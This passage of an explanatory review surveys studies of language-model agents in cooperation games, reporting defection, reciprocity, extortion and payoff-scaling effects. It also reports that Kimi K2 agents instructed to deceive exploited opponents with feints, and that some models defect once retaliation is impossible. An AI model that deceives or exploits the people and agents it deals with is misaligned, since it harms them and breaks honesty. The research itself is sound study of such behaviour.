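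All four arrangements can support full cooperation in theory, but the agents' success with them varied widely. The averages below come from Tewolde and colleagues, and the columns for single games show their reported raw payoffs, rescaled in the same way.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
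| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, long record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts have the highest average largely because of the public goods game, where each agent faces two others. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts perform similarly, and in the trust game repetition performs best. A different choice of games could therefore change the ranking.

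Reputation worked poorly, and the details suggest that the agents did not understand its purpose. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis free-rode or undercut in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before anyone had a record. The long record produced less cooperation than the short one, although in theory it should work better. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, agents under reputation also tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, even though a selfish player then has less reason to protect its reputation.

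Mediation and contracts depend on the quality of the agents' proposals. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the mediators that agents proposed made it an equilibrium for every agent to delegate. In the other two games the rate was about 22% lower. One good proposal was often enough, since in most settings at least one won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not reliably delegate to the winning mediator.

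Contracts raised the total payoff, but the models shared it unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts, more than it would have received from universal cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. In the public goods game, Claude's average fell below the payoff from universal defection, though that figure varied widely between runs.

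### Selection among the models

Users may abandon models that earn little, so the mix of agents in an economy could change over time. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which types that earn more than average become more common. They begin with equal shares of the six models. If model i has share xᵢ and earns an average of fᵢ against the current population, its next share is

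xᵢ′ = xᵢ exp(ηfᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(ηfⱼ),

where η, set at 0.1, controls the speed of change. They repeat this step 1,000 times and record what the final population earns.

With no arrangement, selection lowered the average from 0.072 to 0.021 because it favored models that cooperate less. A model's expected score in the prisoner's dilemma is 2q + 1 − p, where p is its own cooperation rate and q is the average rate at which others cooperate. In a one-shot game every model faces the same population and therefore the same q, so a lower p always earns more. As GPT-4o's share shrinks, the other models lose the points they had been earning from its cooperation.

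Selection raised the average score to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. Under these arrangements, a model's own behaviour affects what it gets from others. A partner can answer defection with defection, a mediator can withhold cooperation from a player who does not delegate, and a contract can charge for defecting. Models that cooperate on these terms do well against each other, while models that exploit careless partners eventually have none left to exploit. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B was the second-highest earner at the start of selection and the second-lowest at the end. Reputation has no score after selection because partners change constantly, so there is no fixed table of payoffs between models.

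These high scores come from a population that selection has already filtered, so they do not predict how a mixed group of today's agents would behave. The population also included only six general-purpose models. A developer could train an agent specifically to exploit weak contracts or forgiving partners, and Tewolde and colleagues leave testing such agents to future work.

### Does reasoning reduce cooperation?

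Earlier experiments had linked selfish play to reasoning, meaning the text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared pairs of models with and without it in one-shot games, with 100 trials for each. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and can keep them or give them to the partner, who receives double. The payoffs are exactly those of CoopEval multiplied by 100. Their public goods game has four players and doubles the contributions. The percentage of trials in which each model cooperated was:

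| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

OpenAI's o1 may differ from GPT-4o in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in the public goods game. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly. Cooperation fell by about 60% when it wrote out five or six reasoning steps first, and with fifteen steps it cooperated in 33% of trials. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

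They then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups averaged 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on and o1 cooperated somewhat more, and overall cooperation ended below 50%.

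*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide in a longer game. Seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds. In each round, every copy has 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the game multiplies contributions by 1.6. Each copy also chooses between a group whose members can reward or punish one another and one whose members cannot. The four models without built-in reasoning averaged between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens and never free-rode (gave 5 tokens or fewer). OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 and free-rode in 69% of cases.

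The results for o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, were more mixed. It contributed more on average as it reasoned more, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But it also free-rode in about 30% of cases at the high setting, compared with 7% at low and none at medium. The researchers could afford only one run at the high setting. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the non-reasoning models came from three developers, so part of the difference between the two groups may reflect how OpenAI trained its models.

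CoopEval further weakens the link between reasoning and defection. Qwen3-30B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash defected as consistently as the reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning, even those that don't reason before answering. If so, switching reasoning off no longer removes its influence.

Other models still cooperate when they answer without reasoning first. In the prisoner's dilemma of *The Memory Curse*, Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models did so essentially every time. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed, while most of the language models cooperated more than people in both conditions. Cooperation also varied by developer. In *Large language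 models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Anthropic's models cooperated in 69% to 72% of their moves in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and Google's in 8% to 57%.

The cleanest comparisons turn reasoning on and off in a single model, and their results differ. Reasoning greatly reduced cooperation in GPT-4o and barely affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made no visible difference in Gemini 3 Flash, which already defected without it. Reasoning can therefore reduce cooperation, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for defection.

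### Disposition or obedience

CoopEval tells its agents to maximise their own points, so they may defect only because they are following that instruction. The instruction may also explain why their written reasoning almost never mentioned trust or the welfare of the group in the games without an arrangement.

GPT-4o's cooperation is just as ambiguous. It sometimes identified an action as dominant but still gave the alternative some probability, on the grounds that it should stay unpredictable. This looks more like confusion about the game than generosity.

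However, obedience cannot explain all the selfish play in these experiments. Li and Shirado did not give their agents a goal, and neither did Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, yet DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in 200 trials and o1-mini usually free-rode. The selfish goal appears to have come from the models themselves. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write its own reasoning steps, and in one trial the fifth step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest.

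A defender of the obedience explanation could answer that the prompt still implied the goal, because a text that describes a game, lists points and asks for a choice resembles a textbook exercise in which the expected answer is to maximise one's score. Li and Shirado also told the agents that future interaction was uncertain, which gave a cautious player some reason to cooperate. That instruction makes the agents' defection more surprising and their cooperation harder to interpret.

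Comparing the studies does not isolate the effect of the instruction either. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas and about half of CoopEval's, although the incentives were the same. But CoopEval also asked it to reason step by step, which alone sharply reduced its cooperation in the public goods game, and the two prompts word the choice differently. A proper test would vary only whether the model is told to maximise its own points.

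Even then, a cooperative default might be a product of training that later training could remove. Li and Shirado suggest that it comes from training with human feedback, which rewards considerate answers. A working draft by Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, offers some support. In a four-player public goods game, Qwen 2.5 models with instruction training opened with higher contributions than versions without it.

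The results under the arrangements show that defection was not a fixed habit in the newer models. Given the same instruction to maximise their own points, they cooperated much more once cooperation served that goal, and the reasons they gave most often were still self-interest and equilibrium play. Tewolde and colleagues favour arrangements over prosocial prompts or training because arrangements do not depend on every user and developer wanting a considerate agent. A company that tells its purchasing agent to get the best terms it can is giving much the same instruction as CoopEval. It should expect similar behaviour whether that behaviour comes from the instruction or from the model's own disposition, though the cause matters more for users who state no goal.

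## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas: do models reciprocate?

Agents cooperated much more in CoopEval when games were repeated, but an average score does not show how they sustained that cooperation. An agent that ignores defection can cooperate as often as one that retaliates, but its partners have no selfish reason to cooperate in return. Researchers can tell such agents apart in a repeated game by checking how each move depends on earlier moves.

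### How to read a strategy from the moves

Suppose a scripted partner cooperates (C) in every round of a prisoner's dilemma except the third, when it defects (D). With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, four simple strategies would do as follows:

| Strategy | Moves against C C D C C C | Own points | Partner's points | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
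| Always cooperate | C C C C C C | 10 | 13 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C C | 11 | 11 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Grim trigger | C C C D D D | 13 | 7 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Always defect | D D D D D D | 16 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 1 |

Two players who cooperate throughout earn 12 points each. Always cooperating is over-forgiving, because the partner profits from defecting and ends with 13. Tit-for-tat is reciprocal, because the partner ends with 11 and would have done better to cooperate. Always defecting is exploitative. Grim trigger starts out reciprocal, but becomes exploitative when it keeps defecting against a partner who has gone back to cooperating.

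The exploiter scores highest only because its scripted partner never reacts. Against a tit-for-tat partner, always defecting would earn 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the next five, for a total of 8, while tit-for-tat would earn 12. An agent's score is therefore weak evidence of its strategy unless one knows how its partner responds.

Researchers more often report the rates in the last two columns, which are easy to compute but don't distinguish some strategies. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both have a cooperation rate of zero after a defection, but only tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once the partner does. Play against a partner who never defects is even less informative, since three of the four strategies would cooperate in every round.

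A more thorough method starts with a list of known strategies and works out what each would have done against the same partner. If a player departs from its strategy with probability ε in any round, a strategy that disagrees with m of its N moves has the likelihood

(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵐ εᵐ.

If ε is 0.1 and the agent played C C C D C C, as in the example, tit-for-tat matches every move and has a likelihood of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. Always cooperating misses once (0.059), grim trigger misses twice (0.007), and always defecting misses five times (0.00001). Researchers can also simulate many games between known strategies and train a classifier to recognise which strategy produced which moves. Both methods choose from a fixed list of strategies, so an agent following a rule that isn't on the list will be labelled as whichever listed strategy it resembles.

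### Two early results that seem to conflict

Akata and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games with each other and with simple scripted partners. GPT-4 scored well in the prisoner's dilemma, but if a partner defected once and otherwise cooperated, it defected for the rest of the game. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, it became willing to cooperate again.

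GPT-4 also coordinated poorly. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones, and a fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 failed to match the choices of a partner that alternated. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion about the models in *Nicer Than Humans*. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games, repeating each game 100 times. The opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability α, which they set at values from 0 to 1. They also quizzed the models on the rules and on past moves, and the models were at least 80% accurate on most questions. Llama 2 could not reliably add up its past points, so they put the totals in the prompt.

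They also limited the record to the last ten rounds because of how Llama 2 played against an opponent that always defected. With the full record, it learned to defect within five to ten rounds, then gradually returned to cooperating, and cooperated fully after round 50. With the shorter record, it kept defecting. A ten-round experiment would have missed the return to cooperation.

The three models responded differently to the opponent's cooperation rate, α. Llama 2 almost never cooperated when α was 0.4 or less, and its cooperation rose steeply between 0.6 and 0.7. GPT-3.5 cooperated 20% to 40% of the time with hostile opponents and did not always cooperate even with one that never defected. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time for every α below 1, but nearly 100% of the time when α was 1. The likelihood method matched Llama 3 to grim trigger at every α, and matched the other two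 models to grim trigger at low α and to always cooperating once α passed 0.6.

Fontana and colleagues call Llama 3 exploitative, but its jump in cooperation between α = 0.9 and α = 1 roughly matches that of a grim-trigger player, which defects permanently after its opponent's first defection. An opponent with α = 0.9 first defects in round ten on average, so a grim-trigger player would cooperate in only about ten of the 100 rounds, compared with all 100 at α = 1. The random opponents also make the motive hard to identify. They never retaliate, so defecting in every round earns the most whatever α is. An agent that defects could be retaliating or simply maximising its points, as the prompt told it to.

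The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Axelrod calls a player "nice" if it never defects first, so grim trigger is nice even though it never forgives. GPT-4 in one study and Llama 3 in the other both behaved much like grim trigger. Differences in the models, the length of the games and the partners could explain the rest of the disagreement. Akata and colleagues looked at the response to a single defection, whereas an opponent with α = 0.7 defects about 30 times in a game, so forgiving it once is very weak evidence that a model is forgiving. No model in *Nicer Than Humans* was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once, the combination that made tit-for-tat successful.

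### Newer models and the last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso tests 25 models on 38 games, most of which last a known ten rounds. His cooperation figures combine ten of these games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other dilemmas. The conditional rates for some of the models are:

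| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Several recent models clearly reciprocate by this measure. But GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperates with any partner, and Llama 3.3 cooperates slightly more with partners who have just defected, which gives those partners a reason to defect again.

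Affonso classifies the Claude models and GPT-4.1 as reciprocators close to tit-for-tat but the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, because the Gemini models cooperate less than 3% of the time after a defection. That rate does not support this distinction, since GPT-4.1 is also below 3% and tit-for-tat would be at zero. Identifying a grudge would require knowing what the models do after a partner defects and then returns to cooperating.

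The last round separates the models more convincingly. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds. Its cooperation rate stayed above 54% through round nine and fell to zero in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate also fell to zero. In their written reasoning, the Gemini 3 models often referred to trust and reputation until the last round, then switched to terms related to strategy and defection. This is good evidence that they had been cooperating for the sake of later rounds.

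Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and in 56.9% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may just not apply backward induction. The conditional rates fit either explanation. If Opus cooperates 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperates and 4.5% after its partner defects, it would cooperate in 56.9% of last rounds if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine. It may therefore have treated the last round like any other.

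The overall cooperation rates need more caution because the models did not all face the same partners. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other as well as scripted strategies, while nine frontier models played only scripted strategies, once for each combination. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. Affonso takes this gap as a sign that more capable models cooperate more. But the gap coincides with the difference in partners, which could also explain it, since models that reciprocate cooperate more when their partners do.

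OpenAI's small models offer a fairer comparison across generations. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. If a company upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to one of the newer models, its agent could stop cooperating. Affonso mistakenly claims that GPT-5 Nano defects 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini. Cooperation fell 33-fold between the two, but defection only doubled, from about 50% to 98.5%.

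### Known and unknown endings

A known last round should affect an agent's behavior only if the agent understands why that round is different. Teo tests this with a public goods game instead of the prisoner's dilemma. Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and every token a copy contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Some groups are told the game has a fixed length, while others are told only the chance that it will continue.

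The largest model, with 32 billion parameters and instruction training, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game's end was uncertain. Smaller models and models without instruction training showed no difference. When Teo made the final round explicit, the large model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings he tried. He concludes that the model associates open-ended games with cooperation but does not reason backwards from the final round. The contrast with the Gemini 3 models suggests that more capable models can reason this way, although the game and the developer also differ.

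Teo also told agents what the others would contribute on average and measured how much the agents' own contributions rose per extra token in that average. The increase was 0.12 to 0.23 tokens for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.25 to 0.34 for one with 7 billion, and 0.47 to 0.70 for the largest. Among people who contribute more when others do, it is 0.5 to 0.7. The largest model can therefore reciprocate about as strongly as these people do when it is told clearly what others will give.

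In actual play, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size. Teo takes this as evidence that the models do not update their beliefs about the others during the game, but contributions can also stay level when agents reciprocate. If every agent contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average, and all start at 10, each will contribute 4 + 6 = 10 in every later round. A better test would be to add a scripted free-rider to the group and see whether the models reduce their contributions.

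### Extortion, reputation and a reminder

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests five open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, against partners that respond to the models' moves. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 answer directly, while Qwen3, Olmo 3 and a small DeepSeek-R1 model reason first. In the test of direct reciprocity, each model plays 30 rounds with either a generous or an extortionate partner.

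William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortionate strategies in 2012. An extortioner cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, but ensures that its own gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the partner's gain. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, it can cooperate with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after both players cooperated;
- 1/2 after it cooperated alone;
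- 7/26 after it defected alone;
- 0 after both defected.

A partner who always cooperates then averages 1.91 points a round, and the extortioner averages 3.73. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, so the partner gains 0.91 over that and the extortioner gains 2.73, three times as much. If the partner always defects, both players soon get only 1 point a round.

Jung and colleagues subtracted each model's cooperation rate with extortioners from its rate with generous partners. The difference was 0.53 for Qwen3, 0.33 for DeepSeek and 0.02 for Olmo, and averaged −0.03 for the two models that answer directly. Llama cooperated more after a partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. The researchers call this passive compliance and regard it as a weakness, because people cooperate less when they face extortion.

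A player who wants only points does better to give in to an extortioner, though, since in the example refusing earns 0.91 fewer points a round. Refusing makes sense for a player who objects to the unfair split or hopes the other side will change its strategy, which these programs could not do. A large difference is therefore evidence of a humanlike response to unfairness, and a selfish agent that reasoned perfectly could fail the test. Llama's behaviour is odd whether judged by points or by fairness, since cooperating with a generous partner would also have earned it more points.

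The reasoning models' written work points to a common mistake. In one passage, Qwen3 lets p be the probability that its partner cooperates, compares 3p points for cooperating with 4p + 1 for defecting, and concludes that defection is always better. The arithmetic is correct for a single round, but Qwen3 treats p as fixed even though its partner's next move depends on what Qwen3 does now.

Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. The difference between Qwen3's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones rose from 0.53 to 0.80. It kept cooperating with generous partners throughout the game, while its cooperation with extortionate ones still collapsed. The effect looks larger in the summary table, from 0.29 to 0.80, because the table compares the average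 of all three reasoning models with Qwen3 alone. The reminder did not help the instruction-tuned model they tried. At least one reasoning model could therefore reciprocate much better than it normally did, though the reminder comes close to stating the answer.

A second test covers indirect reciprocity, in which an agent responds to how its partner has treated others. The models played a single round with strangers who each had a public score between −5 and +5. The reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, and the other models 37 points more often. When told that future partners would see their choice, the reasoning models cooperated 12 points more often and the others 4 points more often. CoopEval's agents made poor use of reputation, but they had to interpret a record of past moves, whereas these models were given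 a score in the prompt.

Without information about reputation, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the other models 20%. This is the opposite of what Li and Shirado found in larger models, and is another sign that reasoning does not generally lower cooperation.

For the group test, Jung and colleagues put five copies of a model in a society where every pair plays ten rounds at a time and no agent can recognise an earlier partner. In some societies, they told two of the five to keep cooperating and not retaliate. The other three then cooperated more if they were reasoning models, but less on average if they were not. So some models respond to a cooperative minority even when they cannot tell who belongs to it. The reminder also delayed the first defection in the society of reasoning agents.

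### Comparisons with people

Many claims that models are more or less cooperative than people rely on human results from other experiments. *Nicer Than Humans* compares models' play against hostile random opponents with human play in games whose payoffs or short expected length discouraged cooperation. The two settings discourage cooperation for different reasons, so the comparison does not fully support the title. Affonso cites human cooperation of 10% to 20% in the last round of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which puts people between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus. But those people played against other people, while the two models played against scripted opponents.

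In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo followed the human experiments more closely. They told five small open models either that they would keep the same partner or that their partner would change between rounds. With changing partners, several models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people. The comparison is inexact because the models' changing partners had no memory of earlier rounds. Still, a model that cooperates this much when nobody can reward or punish it later is probably not reciprocating.

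Fewer studies have models play directly against people. The 2025 version of the study by Akata and colleagues added human players, and GPT-4 coordinated with them more successfully when it predicted their moves before choosing its own. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies and tested ten people under some of the same conditions. They report that models did about as well as the best strategies. When a partner changed its strategy mid-game, the models took 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4.

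However, the human comparison by Singh and colleagues is too unreliable to use. The paper also reports that models adapt worse than people, but its text and table disagree about who cooperated more after the switch. According to the text, people did, but in the table they cooperated less than the models (62.3% against 66.8%). Some of the scores also look impossible. People who faced an unchanging strategy reportedly cooperated in 78.5% of rounds and averaged 4.12 points. Cooperating earns at most 3 points and defecting at most 5, so if both figures cover the same rounds, the highest possible average is 0.785 × 3 + 0.215 × 5 = 3.43.

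### Strategies written in advance

A model that plays badly move by move may still be able to describe a good strategy. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe complete strategies, which GPT-4o then turned into programs. For each model and style of prompt, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and had them play matches of 1,000 rounds.

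The neutral strategies are the most informative because the prompt did not ask for any particular attitude. They usually opened by cooperating and then followed something like tit-for-tat, and they cooperated with each other in almost every round. But tit-for-tat is famous, and the models recognised the game even when the researchers disguised it, for instance as a trade negotiation. The result shows that the models use a familiar reciprocal strategy without being told to, but it does not show that they could have devised one.

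The aggressive strategies did not generally earn more. GPT-4o's strategies averaged these points per round with the basic prompt:

| | Against cooperative | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| **Aggressive** | 2.09 | 1.81 |

Cooperative strategies score higher than aggressive ones against a cooperative opponent but lower against an aggressive one, so the choice between them is a stag hunt. If agents meet at random, the cooperative strategies score higher on average once they make up about 22% of the population (0.26 / 1.17). When GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its strategies before they played, the cooperative ones scored higher against both types. Whether competition favours aggression can therefore depend on how carefully a model drafts its strategy.

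Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, also let the programs read each other's code. In theory, this makes cooperation possible even in a single round. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and otherwise defects. Both then cooperate and earn 2 points. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the first player earns at most 1 point, so neither gains by switching. Unlike a promise in a chat, the code is a commitment that the other side can check.

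The method works only if agents can understand code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed models 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly in 88% of cases, and in 84% after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Mistral Small's accuracy was 40% when it answered immediately and 80% when it reasoned first. Strategies that involve chance were harder for all the models.

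In the games, copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a program. They then went through ten cycles of watching it play ten rounds, reading the opponent's code and revising their own. Some had instructions to maximise their points, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score substantially more. A stronger programmer might still succeed in deceiving a weaker one, which these games did not test because the same model wrote all the programs.

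### What stays the same between rounds

Willis and colleagues' matches last 1,000 rounds, but the options and payoffs never change, and a tit-for-tat program needs to remember only its opponent's last move. Repeating the game therefore tests whether an agent remembers earlier moves and responds to them, but not whether it can foresee how its actions will affect a resource.

Reciprocity also protects less when a defection does lasting damage. In an ordinary repeated game, a tit-for-tat player can retaliate against a defection, return to cooperating and lose very little. On the pasture described earlier, a single defection destroys the grass, so retaliating in the next round saves nothing. An agent has to foresee the damage and persuade its partner to hold back before either defects.

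## How wording, payoff scale and the record of play change the result

A researcher can present the prisoner's dilemma to a language model as a story about two suspects or as a bare list of points, in English or in Arabic, with payoffs of 3 or of 3,000. These choices make no difference in game theory, but if they change how often agents cooperate, a cooperation rate measured with one prompt depends partly on that prompt. Several researchers have therefore kept a game fixed and varied only its presentation.

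### Why the size of the payoffs should not matter

Payoff size makes a clean test because theory predicts exactly no effect. Suppose a researcher multiplies every payoff in the standard table by a positive number λ, so that 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 3λ, 2λ, λ and 0. If Player 1 cooperates with probability p and Player 2 with probability q, Player 1's expected score changes from 2q + 1 − p to

λ(2q + 1 − p).

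Cooperating less still raises the score, whatever λ is. In the repeated game, the grim trigger still sustains cooperation when

δ ≥ (3λ − 2λ) / (3λ − λ) = 0.5,

because λ cancels. The new table is the same game in different units, like a price in cents instead of dollars.

This prediction assumes that the agent cares only about points. Suppose an agent also values cooperating for its own sake, at half a point regardless of the payoffs. In the standard table, cooperating earns one point less than defecting, so the agent defects. If the payoffs are a tenth of the size, cooperating earns only 0.1 points less, so the agent cooperates. Such an agent should therefore cooperate less as the payoffs grow.

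Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran this test with FAIRGAME, a program that turns the description of a game into prompts in several languages, runs the game and records the moves. Two copies of a model play suspects under interrogation for a known ten rounds, and each tries to minimise its total penalty. At λ = 1 the penalties are:

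| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

The researchers used ten values of λ, from 0.01 to 1,000, and five languages. They also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. Six models played 2,000 games each, 12,000 in all.

### What happened when the numbers changed

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the payoff scale. The table gives each model's percentage of cooperative moves at five of the ten scales, and the gap between its highest and lowest rates over all ten.

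| Model | λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.1 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

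To check whether the gap was larger than chance would produce, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. For every model, the shuffled labels almost never gave a gap as wide as the real one.

Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the payoffs grew, as an agent with fixed goodwill would. GPT and Grok became more cooperative. Grok seems to have responded to particular numbers rather than consistently to higher stakes. It cooperated in 81.5% of moves at λ = 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5 and 80.9% at 1, then 87.7% at 10, 65.4% at 100 and 86.5% at 1,000. Both dips appear in all five languages, though the second is slight in Chinese.

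The effect of payoff scale does not depend on earlier moves. Grok's cooperation rate already varied by 76 percentage points across the scales in the first round. The number of decimal places does not seem to explain the effect either, at least in Gemini 3.5. Writing the penalties with three decimals instead of two changed that model's cooperation rate by about one percentage point, whereas raising λ from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost ten.

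The models answered with almost no written reasoning. One model produced about 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words) over 40,000 decisions, or two per decision. A model that first worked through the game in writing might identify the payoff scale as irrelevant, but these results do not test this.

An earlier study with FAIRGAME, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), found similar disagreement among older models. It tested three payoff scales in English and Vietnamese. GPT-4o defected more when the payoffs were small, Mistral Large defected more when they were large, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern.

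### Language, personality and the story

Language changed how much the models cooperated and how they responded to the payoff scale (λ). At λ = 1, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 86% of moves in English and 50% in Vietnamese, while Grok cooperated in 88% in English and 99% in Vietnamese. As λ rose from 0.01 to 0.5, Claude's cooperation rate fell from 65% to 33% in French but rose from 35% to 42% in English.

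The prompts are not exact translations, so such differences may come from wording rather than culture. The Arabic and Chinese versions describe the numbers as penalties and then tell the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues kept this contradiction so that their prompts would match the published ones, and they treat the five languages as five different prompts.

The personality line had even stranger effects. The next table gives the cooperation rate of agents told they were cooperative minus the rate of agents told they were selfish, in percentage points.

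| Model | λ = 0.1 or less | λ = 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +58 | +68 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

Only Gemini 3.1 followed the instruction at every payoff scale. Qwen did the opposite throughout, cooperating in 7% of moves when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues think the story is the most likely reason for the reversals in Qwen and Grok, because a "cooperative" suspect could mean one who helps the police.

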